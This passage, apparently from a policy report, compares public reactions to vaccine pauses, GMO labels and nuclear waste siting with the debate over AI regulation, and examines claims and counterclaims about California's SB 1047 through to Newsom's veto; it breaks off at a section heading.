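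A more recent trial shows that answering questions can change behaviour as well as intentions. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, gave some of 2,671 Chinese parents of schoolgirls access to a chatbot about the vaccine for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of them had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. Part of the gap could be because having the chatbot reminded parents about the vaccine. But the result weakens the view that discussion is useless, and a chatbot, unlike a clinic, can hold thousands of such discussions at once.

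### Whether an announcement could work in a vote

An announcement works because of the setting. The parent usually trusts the clinician, the child is already in the room, and nobody is there to argue against the vaccine. The parent can accept just by nodding. When legislators tried to require the same vaccine for schoolchildren, they had none of these advantages and met fierce opposition.

A vote on an AI bill is more like a legislative debate over vaccines than a doctor's conversation with a patient. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and many distrust both parties on AI, so there is no obvious person to fill the doctor's role. If supporters suggest that a bill is routine, opponents will explain why it isn't.

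The nearest equivalent is probably in legislatures, where a member who has not read a technical bill often follows a trusted colleague on the committee, much as a parent follows a paediatrician. The sponsor of an incident-reporting bill could accurately tell such a member, without further explanation, that it extends to AI a duty airlines already have. A sponsor who presented a pause on frontier training as routine would be misleading a colleague, who might not follow the sponsor's advice again.

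### What an advocate could use, and what it would cost

For a conditional AI proposal, disclosure looks like the best strategy. Supporters of an audited pause could state in their first leaflet that the audits will cost money, that some models will arrive later, and that nobody knows exactly how well the audits will work. The nuclear experiment suggests that this would lose them some early support, but they would be more credible to sceptics and their opponents would have less to reveal.

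Adding a correction to a leaflet, such as "Companies that pass the audit can carry on training", costs almost nothing. It makes sense to aim it at undecided people, since determined opponents tend to have reasons other than the misunderstanding. Stating what the bill does is also safer than saying it is "not a ban", which repeats the word that supporters want people to forget.

A full explanation takes roughly an hour per person, so a campaign can provide one only to the few dozen people who draft, amend and report on the bill. They have disproportionate influence because most voters will read only a reporter's sentence about the audit clause. A chatbot might reach more people, but only those who choose to open it, and many would want to know which company had built it.

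## Field evidence: what happened when labels, pauses and campaigns reached the public

Five real cases give some idea of how people react outside an experiment, where they often distrust the source of a message or never receive it.

The five cases vary in quality. The first two come closest to natural experiments, in which a real event changes conditions for some people and not others. The third compares the histories of two vaccines, the fourth is a documented advertising campaign, and the fifth is a survey of people who faced a real local decision.

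### Vermont's labels on engineered food

On 1 July 2016 Vermont began requiring labels on genetically engineered food, the only US state whose labelling mandate took effect. Packets had to carry the words "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering". Many scientific organisations opposed mandatory labels, and a common worry was that shoppers would take them as warnings. There were some grounds for this worry, since most willingness-to-pay studies find that consumers value engineered food significantly less than ordinary food, according to *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*.

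*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) tested the prediction with 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country. It used difference-in-differences, which measures the gap between two places before and after a change in one of them. If the gap widens or narrows, the change may be the reason.

Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is the strongest opposition. In the rest of the country, it rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The gap shrank by 0.28 points, about 7% of the level Vermont would have reached if it had followed the trend elsewhere.

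The headline figure, a 19% reduction, comes from a model that gives Vermont and the rest of the country separate trends over time. Opposition in Vermont was rising both before and after the labels arrived, so the model assumes it would have kept rising and estimates a larger effect, 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by the predicted level of opposition with labels. Dividing by the predicted level without labels, the usual way to calculate a reduction, gives 16%.

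The results of the separate surveys raise a more serious doubt.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The reduction depends on a peak just before the labels and a dip just after. By March 2017 the gap was back to about its 2014 level. The labels may have reassured people for only a few months. Congress overrode Vermont's law within weeks and the labels gradually became less common, which would help explain a short-lived effect. Or opposition may have peaked in early 2016 for some other reason, such as attention to the coming labels, and then returned to normal.

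The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters told a telephone interviewer whether they supported the use of engineered ingredients in the food supply, while people elsewhere rated online how concerned they were that such food was a health hazard. A constant difference between the questions would cancel out, but opposition and concern may change differently over time.

There is stronger evidence that the labels did not cause lasting alarm than that they reduced opposition. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, a study of students, is consistent with the first conclusion. Labels did not significantly change which foods the students said they would choose, even among those who noticed the label and thought engineered food was dangerous.

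Kolodinsky and Lusk could not establish why opposition fell, but they suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control by letting them recognise and avoid engineered food. In a Purdue University news article by Wallheimer, Lusk also suggests that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust conclude that the ingredients are acceptable. Either explanation could be true without shoppers understanding genetic engineering any better.

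The nearest equivalent to Vermont's label in AI policy is a label on AI-generated pictures or a notice that a customer is talking to a chatbot. Users can act on that information by going elsewhere, but they can't avoid the effects of a dangerous frontier model that way. Vermont's experience is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to rules on training such a model.

### The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

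On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later. The agencies saw the pause as a sign that safety monitoring was working, but the public could easily have taken it as proof that the vaccines were dangerous. An AI company that delays a training run for safety reasons risks a similar reaction.

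In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) had 557 unvaccinated people read the official web page about the pause while it was in force, then tested their understanding. At least 95% of each group could give the reason for the pause, including a group made up only of people who were neutral or negative about Covid-19 vaccines.

They were much worse at judging the scale of the problem. The page mentioned "a small number of reports" without giving the number, which was six. When asked to guess the number, 69% of the sceptical group and 47% of the other group said 100 or more, a mistake the agencies could have prevented by including the figure.

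Polls at the time found that confidence in the paused Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply. PolitiFact describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which 52% of those interviewed before the pause was announced considered it safe, compared with 37% of those interviewed after. Nearly 60% considered the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines safe, about the same as in earlier polls.

According to SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to get vaccinated, the share who would accept Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 46% to 17% in a week. Men and older women reacted in much the same way, although younger women faced the greatest risk. Some men and older women may not have known that their risk was lower. But even a man who knew this had little reason to accept a tiny extra risk if he could have the Pfizer vaccine instead.

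The pause's effect on overall vaccination is harder to establish. Advisory Board (2021) reported that average daily doses nationwide fell by about 13% in one week that April, from 3.38 million to 2.95 million. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), a Stanford undergraduate thesis, treated vaccination like the spread of a new technology to estimate how it would have continued without the pause. It estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week and left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June.

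The drop was similar for all manufacturers, which Kohler takes as a sign that doubts about one vaccine spread to the others. One would also expect this if most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one. The pause covered the whole United States, so there was no comparison group, and the estimate depends on what the model assumes would have happened without the pause.

Surveys of intentions mostly suggest that the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use had a small effect. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* found that most people knew about the pause but that hesitancy did not rise, even among people interviewed both before and after it. The researchers expected vaccination to keep slowing anyway as willing people got their doses. A follow-up by the COVID States Project (2021) expanded on the finding with regression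 analysis.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated people online. The share who were hesitant about or opposed to vaccination rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 during it, and levelled off afterwards.

The levelling off could mean that confidence had stabilised or that willing people had stopped getting vaccinated, because people leave the unvaccinated group when they get a dose. Suppose that 60 out of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant. If 20 of the willing people get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises to 75%, though nobody has changed their mind. If all 40 willing people put it off, the share stays at 60%.

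People's own accounts of how the pause affected them are even less reliable. Salmon and colleagues found that 48% of unvaccinated respondents said the pause made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43% said the same of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. But about three-quarters of Mishra and Dexter's participants reported no change in their intentions towards the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. They were asked in a counterfactual format, which has people compare their present view with the one they would otherwise have held. When a pollster just asks whether news made people less willing, those who never wanted the vaccine can say yes to express their dislike of it.

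*COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* has a similar problem. In this online survey, 61% of unvaccinated people who had heard about the clots wanted no vaccine, compared with 41% of those who had not. The gap may exist because people who already opposed vaccines paid more attention to bad news about them.

### The same question in Europe

In March 2021 many European countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because of similar clots, while others kept using it. This gave researchers the comparison group that the United States lacked.

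*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that suspended the vaccine and later resumed it with 9 that never suspended it. First-dose uptake of all Covid-19 vaccines was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries saw the same news, which would hide some of the effect. Vaccines were also scarce, so a dose that one person refused could go to someone else.

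Studies of intentions disagree about the size of the effect:

- Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, found that willingness to have a Covid-19 vaccine fell by 11 percentage points in five countries that suspended AstraZeneca and hardly changed in three that did not. It had partly recovered by April. Their baseline was a single day of interviews, with only about 70 people per country.
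- Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, used weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the European Union. Hesitancy rose by four points in the week after the suspensions, and the effect soon faded.
- *Lack of evidence for correlation between COVID-19 infodemic and vaccine acceptance* (2021) reports no relevant change in intentions in six countries, based on daily surveys of Facebook users.

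The suspended vaccine itself fared much worse. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* reports that after Italy's four-day suspension ended, AstraZeneca doses were 55% below the level expected from the earlier pattern and from Pfizer doses. Two weeks later they were 58% below it. People who switched to Pfizer make this gap look larger, because each of them lowers the AstraZeneca count and raises the Pfizer count, but the suspension still did lasting damage to demand for AstraZeneca.

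The evidence from both continents therefore fits a large loss of confidence in the paused vaccine and a smaller, briefer effect on vaccination in general. An AI company that withdrew a model over a safety problem might similarly lose customers for that model without turning the public against AI.

The comparison is weaker for a training delay, because a delay doesn't require people to make a decision about their own health within days. The political effect could also be the opposite. Health officials feared that people would see the pause as proof of danger, but campaigners for a law on frontier models might welcome that reaction.

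### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

Like HPV, the hepatitis B virus can spread through sex and cause cancer. Most American states adopted childhood vaccination against it with little argument. But when state legislators tried to require the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls, the political fight that followed blocked such laws in every state but one, according to Kahan (2013) in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*.

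The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, points out that hepatitis B vaccination stayed above 90% throughout those years, so parents were not turning against all vaccines of this kind.

Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, attribute the difference to decisions by the HPV vaccine's manufacturer. Health agencies had approved earlier childhood vaccines through an administrative process that attracted little political attention. The manufacturer's decisions brought the HPV vaccine before state legislatures, where people could see which side each party took. Kahan and Landrum argue that this triggered identity-protective cognition, in which people accept or reject evidence according to their group's views.

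Experiments support part of this account. Participants tended to believe information about the HPV vaccine's risks and benefits when it fit their cultural outlook. They became more divided when news reports suggested that rival groups were fighting over the vaccine, or when fictional advocates' appearance hinted at such a conflict.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the HPV vaccine made parents think about their daughters' sex lives. The Cultural Cognition Project replies that every such argument applied equally to hepatitis B, but in practice this one didn't. Most American children get the hepatitis B vaccine as babies rather than at 11 or 12, and a mother can pass on the virus at birth, so that vaccine is easy to discuss without mentioning sex.

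The steady rate of hepatitis B vaccination also doesn't show that the vaccine would have survived a fight in the legislatures, since it was already routine by then. With only two vaccines to compare, nobody can separate the effect of the political route from the effects of the child's age or the decade. But more children started the HPV vaccine in the trial after clinicians learned to announce it as routine, which shows that many parents would accept it in the right setting.

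If Kahan and Landrum are right, sponsors of an AI bill should worry as much about who introduces the public to it as about its wording. They may have to take the partisan route rather than ask an agency to set standards quietly, because a binding rule on frontier models would usually need a new law. Health agencies, by contrast, already had a process for recommending vaccines and doctors to deliver them.

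### The nuclear industry's campaign in Nevada

Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for the country's first permanent high-level nuclear waste repository. Many experts thought the risk was very small. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, quote one who called the technical problems "embarrassingly easy" to solve and the political ones impossible. In June 1989, Nevada's legislature made it illegal to store such waste in the state.

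The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, then applied the deficit model by paying for a massive advertising campaign to persuade Nevadans that the risks were small and that the studies should go ahead. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993), in *The Nevada initiative*, describe how the campaign failed and became a controversy in its own right. They blame the campaign's managers for misunderstanding what the dispute was about and for covertly trying to manipulate public opinion, an attempt that was exposed. Above all, they argue, the industry lacked the trust it needed to speak credibly about the risks.

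The industry could have taken a warning from earlier research. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 people in the state. Their willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the Department of Energy to manage it. Industry advertisements could do little to increase that trust, even if viewers fully understood them.

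We can't tell from this case how much harm the campaign did, because there was no similar state without the advertisements to compare with Nevada, and opposition had hardened before they appeared. Advertisements from a trusted source might have failed too, because Congress had already singled out Nevada to take waste from the rest of the country.

AI companies that advertise the safety of their own models would be in a similar position, since most Americans distrust the companies' leaders. Campaigners for restrictions have an easier task because they are not asking people to accept a hazard, but they could still lose credibility if reporters discovered that they had hidden who was paying them.

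### Offering money to a Swiss community

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asked again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in one survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. Standard economics predicts that compensation should raise acceptance, or at least not lower it. The size of the payment made no difference.

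The usual explanation is crowding out, in which a payment weakens people's wish to do their civic duty. Someone who would accept the site because the waste has to go somewhere may refuse to do it for cash. Another explanation is that the money made the site seem more dangerous, since nobody pays people to accept something harmless. But the amount offered made no difference, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because a larger payment should have made the site seem even more dangerous.

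Residents were answering an interviewer rather than voting, and they may have refused the first offer in the hope of a better one, or because they felt that saying yes would make them look as if they could be bought. The economist Bolle mentions a related experiment that measured behaviour, in which Israeli kindergartens introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, and parents then came even later.

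Most AI safety proposals offer the public no payment. The closest parallel to the Swiss case is a company that offers a town money to host a data centre. Even this comparison may fail, because the Swiss residents could see the waste site as a duty to their country, but few people are likely to feel a civic duty to host a company's computers. Paying for the electricity and water that a data centre uses would also repay a cost, and people may judge that differently from a reward for consent.

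### Survey predictions and what happened

The Swiss result is itself from surveys, so it can't test how well surveys predict events. The other cases can, at least roughly.

| Case | What surveys and experiments suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont's labels | People value engineered food less, so labels might put them off | No lasting rise in opposition, and possibly a temporary fall |
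| Suspended vaccine | Nearly half of unvaccinated Americans lost confidence in the paused brand | In Italy, doses of the suspended brand fell by more than half against expectations |
| Other vaccines | 43% of unvaccinated Americans said they were less willing to have one | Most studies found a small, brief change in intentions or none; the effect on US uptake is disputed |
| HPV mandates | Signs of conflict between groups make people more divided | Political disputes blocked laws in every state but one |
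| Nevada campaign | A persuasive text wins more support for a nuclear plant than a balanced one | The campaign failed |

Surveys predicted well what happened to the suspended vaccine brand, but people's own reports greatly overstated the damage to other vaccines. In Vermont and Nevada, the effects went in the opposite direction to those predicted from experiments. Reducing every survey effect by the same percentage would therefore not give reliable estimates of real-world effects.

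The errors are understandable because the studies left out conditions that the public faced. A study of what people would pay for engineered food makes them think about the label, while a shopper is also thinking about price and brand and may be in a hurry. In the British experiment on a nuclear plant, no distrusted industry paid for the text and no state officials argued against it. This fits Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that framing has smaller effects when people hear both sides.

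The HPV experiments came closer to predicting the real reaction because they included the political conflict. Researchers who want to predict the reaction to an AI bill should therefore show participants the bill's text, who supports and opposes it, and what each side is likely to claim.

### Trust, control and the first speaker

Trust affected how people interpreted the vaccine pauses. Among unvaccinated Americans who did not trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 64% told Salmon and colleagues that the pause made them less willing to have a different vaccine. Among those who trusted the CDC, 22% said this, while 44% said the pause made them more willing. In Europe, Carrieri and colleagues found that the suspension raised hesitancy by over eight points more among people with low trust in science than among those with high trust, who hardly reacted.

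Understanding may still have mattered. In Mishra and Dexter's test, each extra right answer was associated with 39% lower odds of intending to refuse vaccination in the sceptical group, and 52% lower odds in the other group. But people who distrust the CDC may read its web page carelessly or reject what it says when they answer, so distrust could explain both their wrong answers and their intention to refuse. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people a clear or vague description of an audited pause, from a trusted or distrusted sender. If the sender made most of the difference, rewriting the description would achieve little.

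A sense of control could explain why some risks caused less resistance than others. Vermont's shoppers could avoid labelled food, and Americans who feared one vaccine could usually choose another. Nevadans had no such choice about Yucca Mountain. Yet before anyone mentioned money, about half of residents in the larger Swiss survey said they would accept a waste site. The Swiss site was for less dangerous waste, so the comparison with Nevada is only suggestive.

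Individuals can't opt out of the risks from frontier models, but a law can offer them shared control, for example through independent inspectors or a way to shut a model down. This may partly explain why the idea of an off switch was so popular.

The evidence that it matters who speaks first is the weakest of the three. In the HPV case, the first speakers were also partisan, and their partisanship may have mattered more than their speaking first. In Italy, newspapers reported the blood clots before the regulator acted, but the economists found no significant fall in AstraZeneca doses until the authorities stepped in, so the speaker's authority apparently mattered more than who spoke first.

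An AI bill's sponsors can't control which politician or newspaper most voters hear from first, but if they recruit supporters from both parties before the bill becomes news, the first report is less likely to present it as one party's project.

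## A documented case: California's Senate Bill 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) is an unusually good test of whether misreading can defeat an AI proposal. The legislature published each version of the bill, and supporters and opponents put their claims in writing, so anyone can check those claims against the text.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. Legislators rewrote it in June and August, then passed the final version at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

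### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to two groups of developers:

- those who trained a new model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million;
- those who fine-tuned such a model, meaning that they trained it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost above $10 million.

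Before training, these developers had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets and dangerous information removed. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI system's acts, under little human oversight, that would be serious crimes if a person committed them.

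The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, but it did not require a licence to train or release a model. It required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It also barred them from punishing whistleblowers.

If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

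Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, identifies four points on which opponents misdescribed the bill. The opponents had a better case on some of these points than the title suggests.

### Reasonable assurance or proof of safety

An April version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have let developers exempt a model from most duties if they determined, before training it, that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Opponents wrote in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the exemption would require developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models in certain ways. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22, because developers can't test a model that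 doesn't exist yet.

The Chamber was right about the timing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, called the arrangement confusing and proposed abolishing the exemption. But the exemption had always been optional, and a developer without one could still train a model if it adopted the required safeguards. The bill therefore never required a guarantee, though the phrase "exclude the possibility" made it easy to think it did.

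After the June amendments, a developer's safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings, researchers at Caltech nevertheless objected that the bill required a virtually impossible degree of confidence.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) made a similar claim in August, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, though by then it was false. She wrote that developers could not possibly "predict every possible use of their model". As Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei*, they didn't have to, because the bill concerned a few very severe harms and called only for reasonable safeguards.

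In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Brookings thinks that the misreading probably contributed to this change, and that the new standard was less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty.

But there was also a good reason for the change. In a letter to Wiener, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the bill explained what "reasonable assurance" did not mean but never defined it. Courts, by contrast, have applied the reasonable care standard for centuries. Legislators might have made the same amendment even if everyone had read the clause correctly.

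### Perjury or honest error

Until August, the bill would have required a senior officer of each company to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied with it. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

This was false, because perjury in California means wilfully stating something one knows to be untrue. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, published on its website, Andreessen Horowitz made the more defensible claim that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could put a developer in jail. That was true of a deliberate lie, but a reader could easily take "misrepresenting" to include a mistake.

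The firm's lawyers made a better argument. An officer would have to swear to the size of harms that a model "may reasonably cause", which is a matter of judgement. Fear of prosecution might lead companies to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates useless. That was a reasonable prediction, even though an officer who left out a risk in good faith would have committed no crime.

Legislators removed the bill's penalty of perjury in August, so only the existing law on false documents applied. Brookings expected the change to make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury. The sponsors therefore gave up little by removing the basis for the most frightening claim about the bill.

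### A shutdown switch for some copies or for all

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a "kill switch". The requirement alarmed people who work on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't turn off a copy on somebody else's computer.

The original definition referred to computers in the possession or control of the developer or of a company that operated a computing cluster. It had an exception for open-source licences, but the wording was hard to follow. In June the committee tried to simplify the definition, and listed three things that a developer must be able to stop:

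1. any training run for a model large enough to fall under the bill (a "covered model");
2. "a covered model" itself;
3. derivatives of such a model, if the developer controlled them.

The second item, "a covered model", was not limited to models the developer controlled. The third item included only derivatives the developer controlled. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so downloaded copies outside the developer's control seemed to be excluded. But a court could also have read the second item to include any covered model, wherever it was running.

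On 1 July Wiener wrote that the amendment made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that only derivatives had to be under the developer's control. On 6 August Li wrote that the bill would put a kill switch in every model above the threshold, and that developers would hesitate to build on programs that somebody might delete.

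The opponents' reading was arguable during those weeks, and Brookings also calls the clause ambiguous. An attempt to make the bill clearer had introduced the ambiguity. In August, legislators added "controlled by a developer" to the second item, which made the claim false.

The bill could still have discouraged open-source releases for another reason. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that openly releasing a dangerous model showed a lack of reasonable care, and people could fear that outcome without misreading the bill.

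The public may never have shared the developers' dislike of a kill switch, given how popular a guaranteed "off switch" was in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey.

### Large developers or start-ups

Li also wrote that the bill would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs". This was false as a description of whom the bill regulated, because people who adapted an existing model on a small budget would have had no duties under it. Li acknowledged in the same article that academic models fell below the threshold.

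Andreessen Horowitz made three more detailed claims, which have to be judged separately.

The firm first pointed out that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. The bill did not exempt start-ups, so one that spent more than $100 million training a single model could have been covered. Wiener's assurance that start-ups were not covered was therefore too simple.

The second claim was that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The June text set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations but no dollar amount. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the fine-tuning threshold would cost about $30 million, which few small firms could afford. But if computing became ten times cheaper, it would cost about $3 million. The claim was therefore misleading about 2024, though it was a reasonable worry about the future. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author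 Amendments Overview* that legislators responded by adding a $10 million minimum, which no agency could change.

Finally, the firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. This was false, because the duties fell on developers, and people who fine-tuned a model became developers only if they exceeded the limit.

Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped releasing models for them to build on, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) warned. Nobody could check this prediction against the bill's text, and a higher threshold would not have removed the concern entirely.

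### Two polls about one bill

In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll in which more voters opposed the bill than supported it. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question. A month later the AI Policy Institute, which supports AI regulation, agreed on the wording of another poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of the bill. The institute published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024). Each poll sampled roughly 1,000 likely California voters online.

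| | Chamber poll, 9–12 August | Joint poll, 13–14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the bill covers | "small startup companies" | "developers of large AI models" |
| What they must do | Implement "orders from state bureaucrats" | Implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance |
| Enforcement | "tens of millions of dollars in fines" | "civil actions for violations" |
| Argument for the bill | None | AI could aid cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons |
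| Argument against it | Companies, investment and jobs could leave California | Power could become concentrated in the AI industry, and open-source AI could suffer |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |
| Net support | −18 points | +37 points |

Net support differed by 55 points between the polls. The American Prospect reports that the AI Policy Institute's own early-August poll had found 65% support, so the month between the polls doesn't explain the gap.

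The Chamber told the magazine that its question came directly from the language of the bill. Parts of it did, since the bill still provided for a new state agency at the time, and penalties for a very expensive model could reach tens of millions of dollars. But a company that could owe such a penalty would hardly be a "small" start-up, and the question didn't mention safety. Just before asking it, the Chamber had also told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

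The joint question was much fairer, though not perfectly neutral. It gave the bill's full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, whose wording favors the bill. The Chamber's question gave only the bill's number.

The two questions differed in too many ways to attribute the 55-point difference to one phrase. To isolate the effect of the start-up claim, a pollster would need a split-sample experiment that changed only the phrase "developers of large AI models" in the joint wording. Neither poll measured what voters already believed. The Chamber told its respondents in the question that the bill would fine small start-ups, so their answers can't show how many Californians already believed this.

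Later questions in the joint poll suggest that the bill's initial 37-point lead was less secure than it first appeared. After reading further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and organisations on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%, a lead of 15 points. Voters who understood the bill might therefore still have followed politicians and experts they trusted.

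### Whether misreading killed the bill

The legislature passed the bill despite misreadings of it. The Assembly approved it by 49 votes to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9. More senators opposed it than in the spring, even though the August amendments had weakened it, so the campaign against the bill may have had some effect.

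That left the governor. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for refusing to sign:

- By covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- It did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and it applied strict standards even to basic functions of a large system.
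- Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and keep pace with the technology.

Newsom made none of the four disputed claims in his veto message. He did not write that developers would have to prove their models safe, go to jail for mistakes or switch off other people's copies. He correctly described the bill as covering only the most expensive models and objected to that limit, so he cannot have thought it covered small start-ups. He also rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

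The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gave the supporters' account based on anonymous sources, called the governor's veto message a pretext because nobody in the debate had been asking for stricter rules on small models. It blamed the veto on wealthy technology investors close to the governor, including a major donor who had apparently lobbied against the bill.

Lobbying over the bill was heavy. The American Prospect reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator hired lobbyists with ties to Newsom. Three members of Congress from Silicon Valley who urged a veto had together received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose industry groups opposed the bill, or from their employees. But technology firms and their staff would probably donate to Silicon Valley's representatives whatever they thought of one state bill, so these donations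 don't show that money decided the members' position.

Many opponents also had objections that did not depend on misreading the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged the amendments but objected that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse". This is close to Newsom's second reason, so his position was less eccentric than Astral Codex Ten suggests. CalChamber (2024) reports that Representative Zoe Lofgren thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

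Amending the bill won over few of these people. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked legislators for the August changes but wrote that substantial problems remained with the bill's "underlying construct". This resembles the vaccine experiments, in which people gave up a false belief but remained opposed.

The main exception was Anthropic, which had criticized the bill but now wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic already understood the bill very well, and its view changed after legislators amended the bill at its request. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings considers this the most significant amendment and thinks it greatly weakened the bill.

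Misreadings of the bill may still have reached Newsom indirectly. Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that the congressional opponents prominently cited Li's article, including its claim about the kill switch. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to propose new rules, and Fortune (2024) reports that Li was to lead it. False claims could therefore have made opposition look more respectable without appearing in the veto message. Nobody can measure that influence, and Newsom might have vetoed the bill even if it had been described accurately, given the same lobbying and honest objections.

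### Experts and firms who misdescribed the bill

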